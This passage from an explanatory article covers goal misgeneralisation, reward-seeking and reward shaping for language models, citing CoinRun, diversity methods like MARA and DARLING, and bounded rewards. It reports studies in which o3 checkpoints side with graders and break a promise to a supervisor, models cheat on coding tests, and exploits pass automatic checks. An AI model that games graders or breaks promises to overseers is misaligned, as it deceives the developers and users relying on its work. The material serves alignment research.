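where $z$ measures the trait in each attempt, $w$ is how strongly training copies that attempt, and the bars are averages. For example, 50 out of 100 attempts at walking lean to the left. Of these, 30 stay upright, compared with 20 of the other 50. If training copies only the upright attempts, the share that lean left rises from 50% to 60%. The reward has no term for leaning, and the lean may not even have helped.

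### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Only reaching the coin earned points, and it earned 10. This reward matched the intended behaviour, but in those levels an agent that ran to the right-hand end earned the same 10 points as one that looked for the coin.

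When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged obstacles, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A walker that falls over on a slippery floor fails differently, because it has lost the skill itself.

The agents may not have ignored the coin completely. Even those trained with every coin at the end missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues' baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar advantage of 3.63% for an ordinary agent, but suggests that the agent had simply learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer will run into more coins by chance.

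That agent had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so lack of practice wasn't the problem. The coin was on the right in every level, and the two goals would still have earned the same reward on more levels of the same kind.

#### Breaking the tie

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels, varying the share of these levels between agents. As the share rose, the agents became less likely to run past the coin. But a small share gives an agent only a weak incentive to go to the coin instead of always running right. The next table is based on the assumption that an agent that always runs right misses half of the randomly placed coins.

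| Levels with a randomly placed coin | Average loss from always running right | Loss as share of maximum | Loss in a level where it misses the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | none missed |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 10 |

When the coin is placed randomly in 1% of levels, running right is no longer optimal but is still well within a 1% tolerance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point with a mouse that learns to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. If layouts that separate the corner from the cheese are rare in training, going to the corner remains approximately optimal.

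The remedy in that paper is minimax training, which tries to reduce the agent's largest expected regret rather than raise its average return. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. The relevant column of the table is then the last one instead of the second, and it shows a loss of 10 points on levels where the goals require different behaviour, however rare those levels are. The designer still has to be able to produce some of them.

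Those levels don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the trained agent learned the intended goal, finding coins anywhere in the level. This is encouraging, but the reward didn't guarantee it, because an agent that ran to the last fifth of the level and only then looked for the coin would presumably have earned about as much in training.

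### Whether reward becomes the goal

The CoinRun agent received reward only for coins but learned to run right. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that such differences between what is rewarded and what is learned should be expected. The training algorithm uses reward to change the network's weights, strengthening whatever computation led to the reward. An agent can therefore reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. The hopper is a clear example, since its network receives joint angles and velocities as input but never the reward.

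On this view, it is a mistake to infer an agent's goal from its reward function, because a trained network is the product of a particular history of updates and need not be the policy that is mathematically optimal for that reward.

A reply to the essay *Models don't get reward* agrees that people often confuse being trained with reward and pursuing it, but leaves more room for agents that do pursue reward. According to the reply, training may or may not produce an agent that tries to maximise something, and that something may or may not be reward. The reply considers reward in future episodes an unlikely goal. This matters for the fear that an agent will behave well in training to gain freedom later, because such an agent has to care about what happens after the current episode.

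A related dispute concerns the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the assumptions that have shaped the field and that researchers should re-examine. The hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express as a reward, so someone could accept it completely and still agree with Turner about what training produces.

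Turner's argument shows that an agent needn't represent reward. It doesn't rule out that some agents will, particularly language models that have read about how developers train them. By 2026 researchers had a way to test whether an agent represents reward.

### A test for reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested language models that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that a reward-seeking model would behave differently from a helpful one.

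They first made two copies of a model. One copy trained on invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

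where $f$ is a feature such as writing a list in one line instead of with a loop, and the rate is how often it appears in the model's code. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The styles have no right answer, so a model has no other strong reason to switch.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but models can recognise that as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a model that chose the users' preference because it thought a grader would reward that choice.

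The documents also have to set two parties against each other. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support EU law, not because it cared about the EU.

#### Results from o3

The researchers applied the test to checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. The gaps changed comparatively little when the test set users, leadership and EU law against one another.

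Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
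| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference to the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect, making the model keep its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

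The test seems to measure what it is supposed to. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

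The o3 results come from a single training run and mainly from coding tasks, where models get especially strong cues about what a grader checks. Because the released o3 went through further training, the results don't show how it behaves. They are still evidence that the claim "reward is not the optimization target" can become less accurate as training continues. Unlike a hopper's behaviour, which can't depend on beliefs about reward, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on them.

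#### Why more varied training may not help

In CoinRun, the designer can break the tie by moving the coin. This is harder with reward-seeking, because the rival goal is to do whatever the grader rewards. Suppose one model tries to do what users want, and another correctly predicts what the grader will reward and does that. They earn the same reward when the grader judges well, but the second earns more when the grader makes a mistake. A new training task can therefore favour the first model only if the second mispredicts the grader.

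More variety could even make matters worse. The toy model in *Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking with behaviours that earn high reward without aiming for it. With 1,000 different tasks, a trick that works on only one gets little practice, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. If training is diverse enough, reward-seeking can dominate in the model even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability raises the diversity needed by about a factor of ten.

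Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so researchers can test competing explanations. The paper also reports empirical tests of the framework on different reinforcement learning set-ups.

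The toy model is consistent with the CoinRun results. Variety in the tasks weakens a shortcut, such as running right, that fails on some of the new tasks, and strengthens one that works on all of them.

Goals other than reward-seeking could also survive in this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seekers are plausible, so are models with similar motivations, and that these pose different risks. For example, a model that wanted training to preserve its current behaviour would also have a reason to score well. A test in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users want might not distinguish this model from one that wants reward for its own sake.

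### The same reward with different instructions

Two models can take the same action for the same reward and learn different lessons if their instructions differ. Suppose a coding task has a flaw that lets a program pass by skipping the hardest tests. A model that skips them is rewarded for going against its instructions if they ask for working code, but for following its instructions if they say that any trick is allowed.

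Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that training a model on open cheating can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The misalignment can spread because the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. Changing the instructions to permit the cheating, a method known as inoculation prompting, partly prevents this spread.

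Inoculation changes what the cheating implies about how to treat instructions, in the hope that the model will behave properly when later instructions don't permit cheating. It doesn't repair the reward or stop the cheating during training, and Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

Redwood Research has suggested going further and choosing in advance what a flawed reward should teach. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing a relatively harmless set of reward-seeking traits, so that if training rewards cheating, it strengthens those traits instead of more dangerous ones, such as a desire for long-term power. The reward would still be compatible with either set of traits, but the model's starting point is meant to influence which set is strengthened. The proposal is tentative,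 and it would require developers to know which traits training is likely to strengthen.

### Learning several solutions and then choosing

Another remedy is to learn several of the tied solutions and choose between them afterwards. For CoinRun, a designer would want one policy that seeks the coin and another that runs right. Both would earn 10 points on every training level, but the designer could tell them apart by testing them on a single level with the coin in the middle.

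SMERL, the method with a bonus for recognisable behaviour, already works roughly like this for walking robots. Kumar and colleagues state the ideal as a set of policies $\bar\Pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\bar\Pi}\; \min_{M'}\; \max_{\pi \in \bar\Pi}\; J_{M'}(\pi)$$

where $M'$ is a possible changed environment. In words, whichever change occurs, the set should contain a policy that copes with it. They prove that every deterministic near-optimal policy is the best policy for some environment in the range they consider, which includes environments with a changed reward. The near-optimal set would therefore contain both the coin-seeker and the agent that runs right, each of them correct for some version of the game. Their proof that SMERL's objective finds a suitable set also requires enough latent values, and their walking experiments used five.

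A diversity bonus might miss the distinction that matters. On the original levels, the coin and the wall are always together, so some policies could jump high and others low while all of them ran to the wall. To separate the two goals, the designer needs levels where the coin and the wall are apart. Those levels don't need rewards at this stage, because the designer only has to see that the policies go to different places.

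Choosing between behaviours that earn the same reward requires more information than the reward provides. The *CoinRun* agent that learned to pursue the coin kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without being given any information about reward there. It could learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level were different things, but not which one the designers wanted, so the algorithm's own assumptions must have favoured the coin. Another designer might have wanted agents to reach the end of the level, and the training rewards would have been identical.

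SMERL gets the missing information by trying each policy in the changed environment, as long as the reward is available there. One episode per policy may not be enough, though. Suppose one of five policies seeks the coin and the other four run right, each picking up a moved coin by accident in half of the levels. After one level each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four ties with the coin-seeker. After ten levels, the chance is about 0.4%.

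A longer trial doesn't help if the reward is wrong. Kumar and colleagues warn that because their method learns several ways to optimise a reward, its robustness and predictability depend on how well the reward matches the real objective. They add that the separate policies may behave unreliably in the real world if the underlying training algorithm is unstable.

Having more policies also gives the designer more to check. If each of five policies had an independent 5% chance of doing something unacceptable, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. That risk is acceptable if somebody inspects the policies and discards the bad ones. But SMERL's trial selects by return alone, so it would keep a cheetah that slides on its back if that cheetah earned slightly more than the ones that run.

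Learning several solutions is therefore most useful when the reward is right but incomplete, as in CoinRun, and someone can recognise the intended behaviour among the results. By choosing that behaviour, they supply the preference that the reward left out. Looking at the behaviour wouldn't have been enough with o3's late checkpoint. A model that is honest for its own sake gives the same answers as one that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, until their beliefs about the grader change.

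## Making several answers equally good when training language models

Exact ties in reward are common when training language models. The model is the policy, an answer to a prompt is an episode, and the reward usually arrives when the answer is complete. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final result with the known solution. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. Every correct solution earns the same reward, whether its method is common or unusual, so the reward has a plateau even without a cap.

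Developers can build a similar plateau for tasks with no single right answer. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) gives this reward for chatbots that play characters:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\, r_{\text{length}},\, r_{\text{diversity}})$$

Each of the three checks gives 0 or 1. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise, so a dull answer that passes gets the same reward as a brilliant one.

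Many open-ended tasks use a reward model instead. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to give the preferred answer a higher score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe the usual way to fit the scores, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

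A lead of 2.2 points corresponds to a 90% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 4.6 points to 99%. Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Scores rarely tie and have no upper limit.

### What happens to answers with equal rewards

A model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the new model $\pi$ to maximise

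$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a third distribution, $G$, by

$$G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

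where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta \log G(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces $R(y)$ in the objective, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second is largest when the divergence from $G$ is zero. The optimal model is therefore $G$, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. The title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* refers to this form, in which the starting model acts as the prior and the reward acts as the evidence that updates it.

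Suppose a model gives one correct answer to a prompt 90% of the time and another correct answer 10% of the time. If both earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so they stay at 90% and 10%. The ratio also stays the same when the model sometimes gives wrong answers. For example, if it starts by giving the two correct answers 45% and 5% of the time and is wrong otherwise, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the optimal model is wrong less than 0.005% of the time, but the rarer correct answer still makes up only a tenth of its correct answers.

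To make the two answers equally likely, the designer has to give the rarer one an extra reward of $\beta \ln 9$, which is about 0.22 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities if the rewards are equal, but it greatly increases the effect of any difference in reward.

| $\beta$ | Extra reward that makes the answers equally likely | Rarer answer's share if it earns 0.05 extra |
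|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 94% |
| 0.001 | 0.0022 | almost 100% |

The coefficient $\beta$ works rather like the tolerance in the walking tasks. A difference in reward between two answers hardly affects their relative probability if it is much smaller than $\beta$, but almost entirely determines it if it is many times larger. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. With that value, if two answers were equally likely before training and one earns 0.1 more reward, it ends up over $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

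GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that even perfect training on the usual objective often produces a model that gives nearly all its answers from one group, which researchers call mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. Both conclusions are mathematically sound, but nobody would see an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$. However, the word "designed" in GX-Chen and colleagues' title suits unequal rewards better than equal ones, because with equal rewards the objective only preserves the starting model's imbalance.

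Changing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't help either. If the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which many researchers expect to preserve variety, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant. Two answers with the same reward have the same denominator, so they again keep their starting ratio.

#### Collapse in practice

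Real training can lose more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often. The optimal model would still have produced some 2s, unless the starting model hardly ever did. An early lead for one number may have grown by itself, as hopping did in the example of the walker.

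*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. In the simple update given earlier for the hopping walker, the change for behaviour $i$ then becomes

$$\Delta\theta_i \propto p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - \sum_j r_j\right) = r_i - p_i \sum_j r_j$$

When each behaviour's reward $r_i$ is divided by its probability $p_i$, training stops changing the probabilities once they are proportional to the rewards. A hop and a two-legged walk that both earn 1 would each settle at 50%, however rare the walk was at first. The method has to treat $p_i$ as a fixed number during each update. Otherwise the average of $r_i/p_i$ is the sum of all the rewards whatever the policy does, so there is nothing to maximise.

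Adding a KL penalty to this method pulls the probabilities towards the starting model's. The paper presents this as an advantage because the penalty can preserve useful behaviours without also having to prevent collapse.

### Raising the reward for rarer good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward only for answers that score at least a threshold $\tau$. From the good answers in each batch, the algorithm picks the one that the starting model was most likely to give, $z$, as an anchor. The new reward is

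$$\bar R(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < \tau \\ R(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like the speed cap, the new reward ignores differences in the original reward above a threshold. It then adds a bonus for answers that were rare before training. In the earlier example, the 90% answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the 10% answer gets a reward of 1.22. Substituting the new reward into the formula for $G$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for every good answer, so the optimal model gives them all equally often.

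In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and gave correct answers as often as ordinary training did. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user prompts and set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. The table gives their results on a separate set of creative prompts. The second reward model was not used in training, and higher values on both diversity measures mean more varied answers.

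| Training | Score from second reward model | Distinct types of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that compare several answers to the same prompt. MARA improved scores more clearly than it improved variety. With the usual penalty, its advantage in the number of distinct answer types is smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. Every trained model's answers also varied less in meaning than the untrained model's.

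GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. With MARA, the model found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than with the standard algorithm, depending on the task and the threshold. Broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed, and in one case the number of clearly different groups of molecules fell from 67 to 59. So evening out the probabilities of individual answers doesn't necessarily produce more kinds of answer.

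One reason is that the formula treats each exact wording as a separate answer. If one idea has a thousand good phrasings and another has ten, the optimal model gives the first idea a hundred times as often.

### Rewards for being different

Li and colleagues instead group answers by meaning. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which pairs mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the fraction of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming play on the same word and the other two are unrelated, the similar jokes each get 2/3 and the others get 1. DARLING then scales this number and multiplies it by the quality reward.

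Multiplying is useful when the reward is 0 or 1, because a wrong answer still earns nothing however unusual it is, while a correct answer earns more if it is rare. This bonus shrinks as the rare answer becomes common. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the algorithm uses the diversity fraction without further scaling. By the formula for the optimum, a correct answer that starts at 10% would settle at about 41%, where the KL penalty balances the remaining bonus.

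Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama, an open model family, on 10,000 user prompts. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, with a correction for length.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
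| Llama 70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The original 70B model suggested Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again.

Besides adding a diversity reward, Li and colleagues removed a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread, which can magnify tiny, noisy differences. For the smaller model, removing that step alone accounts for over half of DARLING's advantage in win rate, but it raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28.

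DARLING also beat GRPO in competition maths, where a program checks the answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the chance that one attempt is correct rose from 23.4% to 26.9%. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct rose from 53.4% to 61.0%, which suggests that the attempts covered more approaches.

#### Numbered roles and a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that closely resembles SMERL, the walking algorithm that rewards recognisable gaits. MoDA replaces SMERL's latent variable with six roles, each specified only by an instruction such as "You are role 1". The model answers each prompt once in each role. An answer earns a diversity reward for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five answers, but only if its score from a reward model passes a threshold. The method also bounds the reward for quality, so an answer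 far above the threshold gains little by scoring even higher.

The threshold depends on five answers from the starting model:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are their lowest, highest and average scores. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, which four of the five original answers would pass. This is a loose tolerance, suited to catching answers that are worse than almost anything the model gave before.

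When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B named 18. On open-ended prompts outside MoDA's training data, the average distance in meaning between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Without role instructions, the model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, so a user who wants one ordinary answer can leave the roles out.

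The results were weaker elsewhere. When the model reasoned before answering, its diversity on one benchmark tripled, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Variety can also be shallow. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book that often appears in top lists. The six roles produced six different titles, but four contain "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

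Role instructions without training produced much less variety than the full method, and training for quality alone reduced variety further. Training for diversity alone gave the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Rewarding the sum of quality and diversity, without a threshold, worked only modestly at a low diversity weight and damaged accuracy at higher weights.

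#### Ways to earn a diversity reward cheaply

A model can satisfy a diversity reward in unintended ways. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the maths model often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was, and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a reward for varied names led a model to put more than twice as many names in its stories. The paper also tried a version that favours keeping the number of names close to the original model's.

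Other recent work builds the safeguards into the reward. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) gives larger bonuses to correct solutions that use rarer strategies, and checks that each solution uses the strategy it names. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for the number of times it marks a change of approach, up to a cap. In a sample of those markers, 83% came with a real change in the reasoning.

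*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a weighted diversity reward to the accuracy reward and cites Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem to claim that the optimal policy stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies to potential-based rewards, which add up to the same total for every complete answer to a prompt and so can't favour varied ones. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and diversity 0.6, a correct answer with a diversity of 0.2 earns 0.52, less than the 0.6 earned by a wrong answer with a diversity of 1.

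More variety doesn't always improve results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tried a diversity reward while training a model to propose research ideas, but the ideas were no more effective than those from the main training method. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measures variety by generating eight answers per problem and comparing only the correct ones.

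### Bounding a reward model's score

Developers also cap rewards to limit over-optimisation, a problem unrelated to variety. A reward model only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable for answers unlike those it learned from. If training pushes the score high enough, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect. A cap removes most of the incentive to keep raising the score.

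#### Where to put the limit

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the reward score at which quality starts to fall, which they call a proxy point. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real one, and the other whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined. The best limits for the two rewards together differed from those for each reward alone because the rewards were correlated.

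Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful method keeps the model close to its starting point while holding each reward at its proxy point. It uses Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable weights that DOMiNO uses to keep its walking policies above a threshold. Setting the limits 10% too low gave faster progress at first but a worse final result, and setting them 10% too high allowed over-optimisation again. Finding the right limit therefore requires some access to the true measure of quality. The team used a combination of automatic text measures in place of human ratings.

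These limits apply to the average reward, so high-scoring answers can make up for poor ones. A cap on each answer's score prevents this, because points above the cap add nothing to the average.

#### Gradual limits

Wang and colleagues apply a smooth bound to each answer. They choose a reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ that counts as good for the prompt, and train on

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

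Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and calls the method Preference as Reward (PAR). (This is a different team from the Fu and colleagues who compared routes across a grid.) The paper also tests a plain cap, $\min(r, 5)$. The table shows what each version does to several scores when the reference score is 0.

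| Original score | Plain cap at 5 | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −5.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.007 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 5 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |

The plain cap makes all scores above 5 exactly equal. PAR and the log-sigmoid make high scores nearly equal, and PAR also makes very low scores nearly equal. The log-sigmoid keeps almost the full penalty for poor answers, so training concentrates on improving them.

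Nearly equal rewards can still strongly favour one answer if the KL penalty is weak. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 1, training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. PAR's experiments used a coefficient of 0.005, at which its bounded reward still multiplies this ratio by about 6, and the original scores would multiply it by about $10^{200}$.

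The log-sigmoid also helps combine goals. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, while another manages 45% and 99%. Their original scores add up to the same total, so a great strength makes up for a serious weakness. The transformation favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained this way also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, which are two easy ways to raise scores.

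The reference has to suit the prompt. If it is too low, the reward flattens while answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the bound has almost no effect. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference to a score that about 15% of the starting model's answers would exceed. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the reward untransformed.

#### What the bound gained

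Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Another language model judged the trained models' answers against those of the starting model, whose win rate against itself is 50% by definition.

| Reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
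| Clipped to a running range | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the original score ruined the model even as the score kept rising. Clipping also failed, possibly because its limits followed the running average. Such limits rise when all the scores drift upwards, so the model can keep getting higher scores. The fixed cap of 5 reduced over-optimisation, as did strengthening the KL penalty.

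The benefit depends on the model and the algorithm. On a second dataset, training Gemma2-9B on the original score eventually drove its win rate to zero, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward. PAR also made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that bounded rewards help mainly by making returns easier for the critic to predict, much as reward clipping did for Atari agents.

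PAR did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so developers had more time to stop training before the model got worse. In a check of 200 comparisons, two of the researchers preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

### Wrong answers that pass

A bound can shrink a reward model's mistakes or turn them into ties, but it can't put the answers in the right order. If a wrong answer scores 8 and a right one scores 3, a cap of 5 leaves the wrong answer 2 points ahead. If both score above 5, they tie, and how often each appears depends on the starting model's habits. Fu and colleagues' reward model ordered only about 70% of test pairs correctly, so ordering mistakes would have been common. If agreeable answers score higher, as they probably did in the user ratings for the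 GPT-4o update, a bound leaves them ahead or tied.

Even a perfect copy of people's ratings would not fully capture what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that people may choose answers that only appear to match their wishes. An answer that looks right and scores above the bound counts as fully solved, so training gives no incentive to improve it. As with capped utility, there can still be an incentive to make passing more certain, which a model might do by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate.

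Automatic checks have the same weakness. A program that passes by exploiting a gap in its tests gets the same reward of 1 as a program that works, so a reward-seeking model would have no reason to prefer the working one. Methods that even out the probabilities of passing answers can make this worse. Suppose 90% of a model's passing programs are one standard solution, 9% are one unusual solution that also works, and 1% are one program that exploits the tests. With equal rewards and an ordinary KL penalty, the optimal model keeps those proportions. When $\beta$ is 0.1, MARA adds 0.45 to the exploit's reward, and the exploit makes up a third of the optimal model's passing programs. DARLING would also give the exploit a higher reward, because it differs from most of the other programs. A developer who uses either method should read the rare passing answers before training, because training will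 make them more common.
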